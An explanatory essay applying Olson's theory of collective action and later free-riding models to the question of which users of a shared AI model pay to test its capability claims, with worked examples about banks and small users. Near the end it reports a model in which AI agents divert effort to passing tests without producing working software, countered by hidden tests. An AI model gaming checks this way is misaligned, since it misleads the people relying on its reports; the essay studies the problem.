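# Who Checks AI Claims When Everyone Could Leave It to Others: Privileged Groups and Large Stakes

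## What is a privileged group, and when does one member pay for everyone?

A privileged group is one in which at least one member gains enough from a shared benefit to provide it without help from the others. The term belongs to the theory of collective action, the part of economics and political science that studies how groups obtain, or fail to obtain, things that all their members want. The economist Mancur Olson gave the theory its general form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even when all of them are rational and agree on the aim and the best way to reach it. Many earlier scholars had assumed that they would.

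The theory is relevant to artificial intelligence because many separate customers often depend on one AI model, called a shared model. Developers and vendors make capability claims, or public statements of what an AI can do or how often it is right, about such models. Testing a claim costs money. If one customer's tests expose a defect and the developer fixes it, all the other customers gain, including those who spent nothing. Each customer therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to test, and whether anyone does depends largely on how the gains are spread among customers.

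### Collective goods and free riding

Olson defined a collective good as one that, once some member of a group has it, cannot feasibly be withheld from the others. Whether a good is collective therefore depends on the group. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route and a private good for those who must buy a seat in the stands. Withholding a good can be possible but not feasible, because shutting people out may cost the supplier more than it is worth. Clean air and national defence are the usual examples of collective goods. Olson extended the idea to any common aim, so that a higher wage is a collective good for the workers in a trade, and a tariff is one for the firms in an industry.

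The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing towards the cost of producing it. The temptation to free ride is the same whatever the others do, because one more payment will not make up the difference if they pay too little and is unnecessary if they pay enough.

Suppose five people can each pay 8 dollars to produce one unit of a good, and each unit is worth 5 dollars to every one of them. Anyone who pays loses 3 dollars, however many of the others pay. So nobody pays and everyone ends up with nothing, although if all five had paid, each would have received 25 dollars of value for 8 dollars. If one of them valued each unit at 9 dollars instead of 5, she would gain 1 dollar by paying whatever the others did, so she would pay for a unit and the other four would benefit for free.

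### The condition for paying alone

Olson worked out this last possibility in general terms, using the example of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. The group's total gain, V, is the assessed value of all their property multiplied by the rebate per dollar, T. One owner's share of that gain, F, is her own gain, v, divided by V, so an owner with a quarter of the property has an F of one quarter.

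Suppose she pays for the lobbying herself, at a cost C. Her net advantage is v − C, or F × V − C. A larger rebate brings her more but also costs more to win. She does best at the point where a small further increase in the rebate adds as much to her cost as to her own gain:

F × dV/dT = dC/dT

The group would do best if she kept lobbying until dV/dT = dC/dT, with F left out. She owns only a quarter of the property, so she stops well before that, once another dollar of lobbying wins only four dollars for the group, one of which is hers. When one member buys a collective good for everyone, there will normally be too little of it.

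Whether she buys any at all is a matter of totals. Collective goods tend to be expensive at the start, since someone may have to set up an organisation or meet some other fixed cost before the first unit appears, so a member can want a little more of a good and still be unwilling to pay for the first of it. She comes out ahead if, at the level that suits her best,

v > C

Dividing both sides by V gives

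v/V > C/V, or F > C/V

A member meets Olson's condition when her share of the group's total gain exceeds the good's cost divided by that total gain. This is equivalent to her gain exceeding the cost, but it separates how concentrated the gain is from how large the total gain is relative to the cost. If a good is worth a hundred times what it costs, one member with slightly more than 1 per cent of the gain is enough. If it is worth only twice its cost, some member must have more than half.

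In an invented example, a bank and a million small users rely on one shared model. A batch of tests costs 100,000 dollars and finds defects, which the developer repairs in the version everyone uses. The repairs avert losses of 500,000 dollars for the bank and 3 dollars for each small user, a total gain of 3.5 million dollars. The bank's share of that gain, about 0.14, exceeds the ratio of the cost to the total gain, about 0.03, so the bank pays for the tests and is still 400,000 dollars better off. The small users save 3 million dollars between them and contribute nothing, an instance of what Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

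Without the bank, the tests would still save 3 million dollars, thirty times their cost. But the largest share of that gain going to any one user would be one millionth, well below the threshold of one thirtieth. A user who bought the tests would spend 100,000 dollars to save 3. Even if each dollar bought a proportional share of the repairs, a user who contributed one dollar would get back only three thousandths of a cent, so no one would pay.

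The bank in this example knows in advance how much the tests will save it, but a real bank would not. If it thought the tests had only a one in six chance of finding anything, it would expect to save about 83,000 dollars and would not pay for them, although the group as a whole could expect to save about 583,000 dollars. Olson's condition therefore has to hold for the gain the large member expects before it pays.

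### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson classified groups by whether any member gains enough from a shared good to provide it alone and, if none does, whether members would notice when one of them didn't contribute.

In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone, so the group needs no organisation or agreement to get it. Olson spoke only of a "presumption" that the good will be provided. He could imagine a group in which every member would gain by paying alone but each held back, wrongly believing that another would pay. He thought it unlikely that they would go on making that mistake forever, but he offered no argument about how long it might last, and a defect could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

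An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough, or has few enough members who matter, for each to notice what the others do. If the bank in the example were replaced by five firms that would each save 60,000 dollars, none would spend 100,000 on its own. Any two could split the bill and each come out 10,000 dollars ahead, but each firm would rather the other four paid. However, a firm that withdraws from a joint effort may cause the rest to withdraw too and so lose the tests, which gives it a reason to stay in. Olson considered the outcome indeterminate, like price-setting among a handful of large sellers. The philosopher David Hume had already observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows that if he fails to do his part the project fails, while a thousand neighbours would each look for an excuse to leave the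 work to the rest.

An intermediate group needs some coordination, which costs money because somebody must find the other members, bargain over the shares and perhaps run an office. If two of the five firms made a deal, they would have only 20,000 dollars of combined gain to cover these costs.

A latent group is so large that one member's decision to contribute or not has no noticeable effect on any other member, so none has a reason to react. The million users without the bank are a latent group. Olson gave three reasons why groups tend to become latent as they grow: each member's share of the gain shrinks, it becomes less likely that any small set of members will together gain enough to cover the cost, and organising the group becomes more expensive.

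One of his illustrations comes close to the checking of claims. The shareholders of a large company have the legal power to dismiss its managers and a common interest in doing so if the managers are inept or corrupt. But someone with a trifling fraction of the shares would do all the work of exposing them and receive a trifling fraction of the higher dividends. Where a company has only a few shareholders, each with a substantial holding, they do control the managers. (Olson made an exception for the investor who wants the managers' jobs for himself, since he is not working for a collective good.)

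A critic asked Olson whether a latent group could overcome free riding by making the good conditional on everyone's promise to pay. Olson replied that if the scheme requires only most members to promise, each can leave the promising to others, and if it requires all of them, any one member can hold out for a bribe. In a group of a million AI users, at least one would hold out.

A more serious objection is that people are not so selfish. Olson answered that even an altruist who wanted her sacrifice to do some good would not waste it on an imperceptible contribution, which he compared to holding back a flood with a pail. This reply is less convincing if tests can be bought in small amounts. In the invented example without the bank, each dollar spent on tests saves the group 30 dollars, so a user who cared about the other users' losses as much as her own would think the dollar very well spent,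 even though no single user would notice the result. Olson's argument is stronger where spending below some minimum buys nothing, or where people give only when they can see the effect. His prediction about latent groups therefore depends on how people behave as well as on logic.

### Selective incentives

Latent groups do sometimes act, as when workers form large unions or doctors form large associations. Olson argued that such bodies rely on "selective incentives", rewards or punishments that fall on individual members according to whether they contribute. The collective good cannot serve as such an incentive because contributors and free riders both receive it. To be effective, the reward or punishment must outweigh the member's share of the cost.

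Taxation is the clearest example of making people contribute to a shared good. Olson observed that no major modern state had been able to support itself on voluntary contributions, despite patriotism, and reasoned that private organisations, which inspire much less loyalty, could hardly do better. Rules that make union membership a condition of employment also compel people to contribute.

An association can attract members with rewards instead of compelling them to join. When Olson wrote, the American Medical Association was one of the most powerful lobbies in the United States, and its political victories benefited all doctors, members or not. He argued that doctors joined largely for other benefits, such as medical societies' help in defending against malpractice suits and the Association's technical journals. In a Michigan survey, 89 per cent of doctors received the Association's *Journal*,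 while fewer than 30 per cent read any medical literature other than that and the state society's journal. Olson contrasted this with the American Association of University Professors, which had some 66,600 members at the start of 1965 but nothing like the same political weight. Professors got their journals and conferences from separate learned societies, so they had less reason to join. On this view, a large association's political work was a by-product of services that it could refuse to outsiders.

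A selective incentive works only while members cannot get the same thing elsewhere on similar terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early unions attracted workers with cheap group insurance. When employers began to provide insurance themselves, workers had one less reason to join a union.

Social pressure can also be a selective incentive, since friends can shun someone who does not do their share. It works mainly where people know one another, and Olson expected to find it in a large group only when that group was a federation of small ones. He allowed that guilt might work the same way, but did not use moral motives in any of his explanations, partly because nobody can observe them, so explanations that rely on them could not be tested. This limits the theory, because although latent groups are bad at acting for themselves, some of their members do contribute for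 reasons that Olson left out. Hundreds of people joined the American League to Abolish Capital Punishment, though few if any can have expected to face execution, and millions vote in elections that their own vote will almost certainly not decide.

### When size matters

The bank and its million fellow users are a very large group, but they are still privileged, since one member will pay. Olson knew his categories allowed this and discussed a version of it in a footnote. Suppose a few people enjoy a collective good so cheap that any one of them would pay for it alone, and millions more then join them without raising its cost. The original members still have reason to pay, so the large group gets a little of the good. Olson called this case logically conceivable but "surely empirically trivial". He assumed that, in practice, the collective goods large groups want cost more than any one member's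 small fraction of the benefit. The only possible example he offered was a mass movement whose followers expect a utopia, since even a tiny share of an infinite benefit can be worth paying for.

There are more ordinary cases in which one party supplies a good that benefits millions of people. The United States has long paid for its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that tracks outbreaks and isolates new microbes around the world. It does this to protect its own population, but people in other countries are safer as a result. The American nuclear arsenal similarly protected Western Europe during the early Cold War. When a programmer releases open software, any number of strangers can use it. Open software is also a best-shot good, meaning that its level depends on the single largest effort, so a second programmer who writes the same program adds nothing.

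In all these cases the benefit is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Olson's claim that larger groups are less likely to be privileged assumes the opposite. Each member's fraction of the gain does fall as a group grows, as he reasoned, but when the benefit is non-rival the total gain rises to match, so each member's own gain stays the same. If the number of small users in the bank example rises from one million to ten million, the total gain rises to 30.5 million dollars and the bank's share falls from one seventh to one sixty-first, about 0.016. The threshold also falls, to about 0.003. The bank still saves 500,000 dollars by spending 100,000, so it still pays.

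The bank's position changes when the benefit is rival. Suppose the tests lead to no repairs and only produce a fixed refund of 3.5 million dollars, which the developer divides among the users in proportion to their losses. With a million small users, the bank receives 500,000 dollars. With ten million, it receives about 57,000, which is less than the tests cost, so it no longer has a reason to buy them. Olson distinguished "exclusive" collective goods, such as a high market price, where whatever one firm sells another cannot, from "inclusive" ones, whose supply expands with the group. But he did not carry the distinction through to his conclusions about group size.

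Later economists found that even a little rivalry can greatly reduce what each member of a large group enjoys. Suppose each member's benefit depends on the group's total contributions divided by n to the power β, where n is the number of members. When β is 0 the good is non-rival, and when β is 1 the members in effect divide the total equally. In standard models with identical members, any β above 0 appears to be enough for the amount each member enjoys to shrink towards nothing as the group becomes very large. When β is 0, total provision rises towards a ceiling as the group grows, even though each member gives less, provided that people want more of the good as their incomes rise.

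Olson also claimed that the gap between what a group gets and what would be best for it tends to widen as the group grows, and this claim holds up better for goods like the bank's testing. The bank decides how much testing to buy based on its own losses, so it would buy the same amount for ten million fellow users as for one million, even though ten million users have far more to lose from the defects it doesn't look for.

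## Is a check on an AI model something other users can share?

The bank's tests helped a million other users because they led the developer to repair the version everyone used. Many checks on AI have no such effect. A lawyer who reads a contract to confirm that an AI summarised it correctly helps herself and her client, but not other users of the same AI. Whether a check is a collective good depends on what someone checks and what they do with the result.

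### Outputs, behaviour and claims

A user can check a single output, such as that summary. She can also check a model's general behaviour, such as how often it invents sources when drafting a legal brief, or a capability claim, such as a developer's statement that its model scores 90 per cent on a bar exam. In each case, other people share the benefit if the result is non-rival and non-excludable, meaning that the checker cannot feasibly keep them out.

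Checking a single output is mostly a private good. The lawyer can keep the corrected summary to herself, and few others would want it because their contracts are different. She would also struggle to buy the check from a general reviewing service. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on how AI may displace the keyboard, argues that a doctor who spots an invented drug dose uses knowledge of the context that a generic reviewer lacks, and that every document needs such checking anew. But if thousands of programmers copy the same AI-written code, whoever corrects the original helps all of them.

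A finding about a model's general behaviour applies to anyone who uses the model for similar work. If the model invents a source in 2 briefs out of every 100, that figure is equally useful to each law firm, however many others use it. The firm that measured it can keep it secret, but can't feasibly stop other firms from using it once it is published.

One test of a capability claim can serve everyone who reads it, because they all read the same claim. Developers often state such claims as scores on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a rule for marking answers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a well-designed benchmark for the most advanced models, once people use it as a public standard, is non-excludable (no one can be kept from using it) and non-rival (one person's use doesn't reduce another's). Its builders pay for experts' time and for checking that the questions work,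 while much of the benefit goes to researchers, regulators and companies choosing a model. The paper concludes that there will be too few such benchmarks.

A test of a developer's claim may tell an individual user little, though. A model could score exactly what the developer says on a bar exam and still summarise shipping contracts badly. A shipping lawyer would learn more from a test on shipping contracts, but that test would be useful to fewer people.

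### What keeps a result private

The simplest way to make a shareable result private is to keep it secret. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which AI does much of the work. They expect firms to treat their records of rare AI failures as a competitive asset. Other firms then repeat mistakes that someone has already discovered.

Secrecy about benchmark questions is better justified, because a developer who knows them can train its model on them, after which a high score no longer shows much. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes this sort of feedback as a threat to the integrity of evaluation once companies compete on the results. Test questions are therefore partly rival, since one developer's misuse of them can spoil them for everyone. A tester can publish the scores and hide the questions, but outsiders must then trust the tester.

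Tests can also be too specific to help other users. If a hospital checks whether a model fills in its own discharge forms correctly, a shipping company learns almost nothing from the result. Another hospital might learn something, depending on how similar its forms are.

The developer might repair even a general defect for only one customer, by adding a filter to that customer's service or adjusting a separate copy of the model. In the example of the bank, this private repair would leave the bank better off, so it would still pay for the tests. The million small users would get nothing, and the bank would have no financial reason to object.

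Publishing a result doesn't guarantee that anyone else can use it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) assembled 101,955 reported results on 5,816 models and checked the documentation of 635 benchmarks against a standard list of what it should contain. The median benchmark's documentation was only 10.7 per cent complete. The paper also found that different parties reported conflicting results. An outsider who can't tell how someone ran a test may have to run it again, even if the test was sound.

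### How separate efforts add up

Finding a defect is a best-shot good, like writing open software. Once one bank has shown that a model misreads negative numbers in tables, nobody else needs to run the same test. The users therefore need only one member whose stake is large enough to justify paying for the test alone, which is Olson's condition. They may also need to coordinate, because otherwise several of them could pay for the same test while nobody looks for other defects.

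But nobody knows in advance where the defects are. Suppose ten firms each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular defect. If they search independently and in different ways, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If they all run identical tests, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Extra searchers are useful until one of them finds the defect, provided they don't all run the same tests.

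Checking a shared model across its many uses is a sum of efforts. The model may draft briefs, answer patients' questions and plan deliveries, and a test of one use reveals little about the others, so each newly tested use adds to the total. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared store of test results, is one such sum, with more than 200,000 results from over a hundred contributions by May 2026. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore noted that an ordinary program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, while the search for its weaknesses might depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. This suggests that software companies should hire more testers, and fewer but more competent programmers.

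When efforts add up, one might expect many parties to contribute. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian showed that they may not. In his model, each party i gains vᵢ if a system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, and the chance that the system works, P, depends on the sum of all the efforts. Like Olson's property owner, each party wants the total to rise until one more unit of effort is worth no more to it than it costs:

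vᵢ × P′(total effort) = cᵢ

The party with the highest ratio of v to c wants the largest total and supplies all of it. The others want less, so they supply nothing.

For example, suppose that x units of testing leave a serious defect undetected with probability e⁻ˣ, and that each unit costs 10,000 dollars. A bank that would lose 200,000 dollars from the defect stops testing when the probability has fallen to 10,000/200,000, or 5 per cent. A retailer that would lose 50,000 dollars would stop at 20 per cent, so it leaves the testing to the bank. With a hundred such retailers, the group's total loss would be 5.2 million dollars, and the group would do best to continue testing until the probability was about 0.2 per cent. No retailer will pay for the extra testing, because another 10,000 dollars' worth would reduce its expected loss by less than 2,000 dollars.

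This example assumes that the bank's tests are as useful to the retailer as the retailer's own would be. If the retailer uses the model to answer questions about refunds and the bank tests it only on loan documents, the retailer has to test refunds itself, pay someone else to do so, or use the model for refunds untested. So one party with a large stake may be enough to find defects that affect every user, but checking a model's many separate uses takes many checkers, or one body that checks on behalf of all users.

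Catalini and colleagues also treat checking as a sum of efforts. They argue that each company that checks its AI bears the full cost, while other companies can use the tools, precedents and safety knowledge it produces. They conclude that companies will check too little unless they bear the whole cost of failures. But the companies in this part of their model are identical, so none of them is equivalent to the bank.

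### Why one round of testing does not last

A safety laboratory can crash one car and learn a good deal about every car of that model for as long as the factory makes it. Tests of an AI model are less conclusive and go out of date sooner.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. If a model invents a source in 2 per cent of briefs, a lawyer who checks 20 of them has about a two in three chance of finding nothing wrong (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). She would need to check 149 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one invented source. If 149 lawyers each checked one brief for their own purposes and pooled their results, together they would have the same chance with almost no extra work. But each lawyer cares mainly about her own brief, so somebody has to organise the pooling.

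Developers also replace models, often within months. Suppose the 500,000 dollars that the bank saves from its tests is spread evenly over a year. If the developer retires the model after three months, the bank saves 125,000 dollars, which is more than the 100,000 that the tests cost. If the developer retires it after two months, the bank saves only about 83,000 and loses money on the tests. The bank can reuse some of its questions on the next model, which makes later rounds cheaper. But *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out that testers must keep renewing their questions as models improve, so the cost of a valid test rises along with the stakes.

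Users may not learn how good a model is even by using it. Economists distinguish between search goods, which buyers can judge before buying, experience goods, which they can judge afterwards, and credence goods, which they may never be able to judge. Medical treatment and car repairs are standard examples of credence goods. A patient who recovers may not know whether she needed the operation. A company can likewise act on an AI's market analysis for years without learning that one of the figures was invented.

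*AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, notes that users can usually observe an AI service's price and speed but can often only partly observe its reliability, even after using it. In its model, two firms each choose whether to sell a good AI or a worse one that is cheaper to provide. A firm with the good AI can buy an honest certificate, but only some users can understand it. Under certain conditions, both firms sell the worse AI, even though users and firms together would be better off if one firm sold the good one. The preprint does not estimate how often those conditions hold. It identifies another limit on sharing, since a published check is of little use to people who can't interpret it.

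A company that can't see its losses may underestimate what it would gain from checking, and so refuse to pay for tests that are worth the money.

### The cost to verify

Catalini and colleagues expect the difference between what AI can do and what people can afford to check to grow. They define the cost to verify a task as

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is the time it takes for the truth to emerge, and S is the checker's experience. A programming error may show up within milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to show up. The formula includes the whole waiting time, not only the hours spent checking, because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until the truth comes out. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can foresee how things will turn out. But experts also earn more, so a checker with twice the experience and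 three times the wage costs one and a half times as much.

In the model, companies give a task to AI when that costs less than a human worker, and people can afford to check the result when checking costs less than it is worth. The gap is the share of all tasks that AI can do more cheaply than a human minus the share that people can afford to check. If these were 60 and 45 per cent, the gap would be 15 points. This subtraction can mislead because the two shares may cover different tasks. If AI did half of all tasks and people could afford to check only the other half, the gap would be zero even though none of AI's work could be checked affordably. Catalini and colleagues therefore also track the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

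They expect the gap to widen because the cost of using AI falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while checking depends on human time and experience. Experience could even decline, because junior staff gain it through routine work that companies are handing over to AI, and experts' corrections can become training data for their replacements. As evidence that junior staff are losing this work, they cite a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests that fewer people are being trained, but it doesn't yet show that anyone has become worse at checking.

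AI makes checking cheaper too. A second model can compare a summary with the contract in seconds, and thousands of test questions can run overnight. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost to verify falls as computing power grows whenever an AI check is cheaper than a human one. Taken alone, this would narrow the gap. But they argue that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it is checking, so that companies believe they have verified work that is still wrong. Catalini called the result a false sense of confidence in an interview with Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*.

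Suppose a company's AI gets 20 contract summaries in 1,000 wrong, and a second AI that checks them normally misses a tenth of errors. If the second AI's misses are unrelated to the first AI's mistakes, 2 wrong summaries get through. If the two learned from similar data and the second misses 80 per cent of the first's errors, 16 get through. The company is still better off than with no check, unless it dismissed its human reviewers because it expected only 2.

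*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), which is about scientific papers, gives another reason to doubt that better AI will be enough. Better generators let one person produce many more plausible papers, while a better checker still has to examine each one. But generators also work on one paper at a time, so this argument holds only if properly checking a paper takes more effort than generating a plausible one. That is not true of all work, and Catalini and colleagues accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce.

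Shared blind spots are a bigger problem with some checkers than with others. A program that looks up every cited case in a court database does not share the blind spots of a model that invents cases. Two similar language models could share many blind spots, and Catalini and colleagues assume that they do, without measuring the overlap. A company could measure it by planting known errors in a set of summaries and counting how many the checking model missed. The result would be useful to every other company that relied on the same pair of models.

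## Who bears the cost when large and small users share one model?

The bank in the earlier example paid for one batch of tests because it cost 100,000 dollars and saved the bank 500,000. The bank could buy more tests, and how many it buys matters to the million small users because they will not buy any themselves.

Suppose each additional batch of tests also costs 100,000 dollars but prevents only half as much loss as the one before, because the first tests catch the most common defects.

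| Batch | Saved by the bank (dollars) | Saved by the small users together (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,500,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,750,000 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 750,000 | 875,000 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 375,000 | 437,500 |
| 5 | 31,250 | 187,500 | 218,750 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 93,750 | 109,375 |
| 7 | 7,813 | 46,875 | 54,688 |

The bank buys three batches, because a fourth would cost 100,000 dollars and save it only 62,500. Each of the first six batches would save the group as a whole more than it costs. The bank spends 300,000 dollars and saves 875,000, one seventh of the total savings, while the small users spend nothing and save 5.25 million.

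The three missing batches would cost 300,000 dollars and avert about 766,000 dollars of losses, so the group forgoes about 466,000 dollars. That is small compared with the 5.8 million dollars it gains, after costs, from the first three. With ten million small users, the group should buy nine batches, but the bank still buys three, so the group forgoes about 6.9 million dollars.

### The "exploitation" of the great by the small

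Olson concluded that in small groups generally, the largest member carries a disproportionate share of the cost because, as in Varian's model, the member with the most to gain buys as much of the shared good as it wants and the others add nothing.

He called this "exploitation" but regretted the word's moral overtones. He kept it because people commonly use it wherever benefits and sacrifices are out of proportion, and he held that a purely logical analysis cannot yield a general moral conclusion. The bank is 575,000 dollars better off because it bought the tests, and the small users have not harmed it.

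According to Olson, members voluntarily buy the right amount only if each pays the same fraction of the cost of an extra unit as it receives of the extra benefit. Under this rule, the bank would pay about 14,300 dollars for the sixth batch to save 15,625, and each small user would pay 8.6 cents to save 9.4. If the bank had to pay half the cost of every batch instead, it would stop paying after the fourth, although the small users would still gain from two more. Nobody is likely to collect 8.6 cents from each of a million people, except perhaps a developer that already bills them.

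### Can the large member make the others pay?

The bank could threaten to buy less unless others contribute. The threat would not work on the million small users, because each would lose only 75 cents without the third batch, and no single user's payment would save it.

A threat is more likely to work against another company. Suppose a retailer also uses the model, and the first batch saves it 360,000 dollars, the second 180,000, the third 90,000 and the fourth 45,000. The retailer would buy two batches on its own, but it buys none because the bank already buys three.

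If the bank carried out a threat not to buy the third batch, it would lose 25,000 dollars, because it would give up 125,000 dollars in averted losses but save the batch's price of 100,000 dollars. The retailer would lose 90,000 dollars. Olson thought that a large member's threat to cut back would not be credible, because the large member would suffer more from the cut than the small one. Here the bank would suffer more only if the money it saved were left out.

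The threat still fails if the bank makes it only once, because the retailer knows the bank would lose by carrying it out. A bank that expects to deal with the same retailer over every new version of the model might think it worth 25,000 dollars to be taken seriously. Olson conceded that bargaining was more complicated than his short account. He also pointed out that a large member can extract little from a small one, so bargaining may cost more than it gains.

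The bank's refusal to buy a fourth batch is credible because the bank would lose money on it. The two companies could buy that batch jointly and save 107,500 dollars between them. After paying for the batch, their combined profit would be 7,500 dollars, which might not cover the legal fees for the agreement.

The bank could do better by making itself unable to test, for instance by disbanding its testing team before the retailer decides. The retailer would then buy two batches, and the bank would save 750,000 dollars at no cost, instead of a net 575,000. Everyone else would have two batches instead of three. So a large stake leads its holder to check only if the holder cannot convincingly commit to not checking.

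### Income effects

The bank in these examples compares money spent with money saved. When the benefit is not money, paying for it leaves the payer with less to spend on other things. In a footnote crediting the economist Richard Zeckhauser, Olson acknowledged that a member who has paid heavily for a good will value its remaining income more. Those who receive the good free are in effect richer and may want more of it. Both effects shift some of the burden away from the largest member.

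The economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986) that if people have the same tastes but different incomes, nobody below a certain cutoff income contributes, and everyone above it contributes all their income over the cutoff.

Suppose three hospitals with spare budgets of $100,000, $80,000 and $40,000 share the results of AI tests. Each wants the total spent on testing to equal the amount it keeps for its own needs. The first would spend $50,000 if it were alone. When they share results, the first spends $40,000 and the second $20,000, which leaves each with $60,000. The third spends nothing because its budget is below that $60,000 cutoff.

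The largest hospital has 45 per cent of the money and pays two thirds of the bill, so it still bears a disproportionate share but no longer pays everything. If somebody moved 10,000 dollars from its budget to the second hospital's, each would contribute 30,000 dollars and the total would not change.

These effects matter more for organisations with fixed budgets, such as hospitals and universities, than for a profitable bank, which can borrow to pay for any test that saves more than it costs.

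### Evidence from military alliances

Olson suggested that his argument could explain why large countries seemed to bear disproportionate shares of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) developed the idea in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treating defence as a collective good for the allies and the size of a country's economy as a measure of its stake. They concluded that an alliance will spend too little in total and that its larger members will pay more than their proportional share, and they offered data from both organisations in support.

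The course handout *International Alliances* lists what NATO members spent on defence in 1964 as a share of national product. The United States spent 9.0 per cent, Britain 7.0, France 6.7, West Germany 5.5, Belgium 3.7 and Denmark 3.3. Among the alliance's twelve largest economies, the United States had about 60 per cent of the combined national product and paid about 71 per cent of the combined defence bill.

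This supports the thesis only loosely. The largest member paid more than its share, but far less than the whole cost. Turkey had the tenth-largest economy and the lowest income per head, yet spent 5.8 per cent. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent the second-highest share while fighting wars in its African colonies that did little for its allies. Across the fourteen members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent is only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The American figure also includes forces that served purposes outside the alliance.

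When economists repeated the test on later years, they found that the pattern weakened after the mid-1960s. One explanation is that NATO came to rely less on the threat of nuclear retaliation and more on conventional forces. A nuclear arsenal can deter attacks on every ally at once, whereas soldiers on one border cannot guard another and mainly protect the country that stations them there. Smaller allies therefore had more reason to pay for their own conventional forces.

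Tests of a shared model can likewise benefit every user or only the one who pays for them. When each user has to test its own uses, the cost falls more evenly, but each test helps fewer people. An even split therefore does not mean that the users as a group get enough checking.

The thesis is also about stakes, and those with the most at stake need not be the richest. Israel spends a larger share of its national product on defence than its richer ally, the United States, because it has more to fear from its neighbours. Likewise, a ten-person law firm that could face court sanctions for citing a case the model invented may have more reason to test the model than a supermarket chain that uses it to write product descriptions.

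### When several users have large stakes

A widely used model may have several customers with equally large stakes. Each would pay to test it if nobody else did, but would rather somebody else paid. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed such situations in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

Suppose N banks each gain U = $500,000 if at least one of them buys a batch of tests at a cost of K = $100,000. They decide simultaneously, without consulting one another. In one possible outcome, one bank always pays and the rest rely on it, but identical banks cannot tell which one should pay. If they all follow the same strategy, each must decide partly at random.

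Let q be the probability that a given bank does not pay. A bank that pays gets U − K for certain. A bank that does not pay gets U unless all the others also hold back, which happens with probability qᴺ⁻¹. Each is willing to leave the choice to chance only if the two options are worth the same:

U − K = U × (1 − qᴺ⁻¹)

This gives qᴺ⁻¹ = K/U, and so the probability that nobody pays is

qᴺ = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

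Here K/U is 0.2. A single bank would certainly buy the tests. With two banks, each pays with probability 0.8, and the chance that at least one does is 0.96. With ten, each pays with probability about 0.16, and the chance that at least one does is about 0.83. As the number of banks grows, this chance falls towards 0.8. With two banks, there is also a 0.64 chance that both buy the same tests, which wastes money.

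Each bank can expect a gain of 400,000 dollars, the same as if it paid for the tests itself, so on average it doesn't benefit from the other banks' presence. The small users are worse off, because they would have been sure of the tests with only one bank and now have a 4 or 17 per cent chance of getting none.

The chance that anyone buys a test is much lower when it barely repays a single buyer. The third batch in the table saves each bank 125,000 dollars. A bank on its own would certainly buy it, but if the first two batches are already in place, the chance that anyone buys the third is 0.36 with two banks and about 0.22 with ten.

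With ten banks in Diekmann's game, there is a one-in-six chance that none buys the tests, even though each bank is responding as well as it can to the others. Olson, by contrast, attributed this kind of inaction to a mistake that he doubted would last.

Olson's doubt is more reasonable if the banks can watch one another and act later. Suppose the defects cost each bank 500,000 dollars at a steady rate over a year. Waiting one more day costs a bank about 1,370 dollars, but saves it 100,000 if another bank buys the tests that day. A bank therefore does equally well by buying or waiting when the chance that another bank buys that day is about 1.4 per cent. If each bank faces that chance every day, the tests arrive after about 37 days on average with two banks and about 66 with ten. The small users lose about 300,000 dollars during the shorter wait and 540,000 during the longer one.

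Two banks could avoid the delay by phoning each other, and ten could do it by setting up a committee. Unequal stakes also help, because everyone expects the bank that clearly has the most to lose to act.

### Can companies check too much?

The theory so far has pointed towards too little checking. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements shows that companies checking their own AI need not check too little.

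In his model, each firm hands computing capacity to an AI agent, a system that acts on its own. The agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without producing the software the firm wanted. Its objective combines the firm's expected profit with a score from the unauthorised task. The chance of a common event that destroys part of everyone's income rises with X, the total capacity that all the agents divert. That chance is 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion.

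An owner can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for code that doesn't work. Verification of intensity s multiplies the weight the agent puts on the score by e⁻ˢ, and its cost rises with the square of s.

Each owner ignores the protection that its verification gives other firms against the common event, which is a reason to expect too little verification. But each owner also assumes that wages will stay the same, so if its agent does more useful work, it plans to hire more people to work alongside it. When all owners verify more, they compete for a fixed number of workers, so wages rise and output grows by less than the owners expected. Without the common event, a small coordinated cut in verification would therefore leave people better off.

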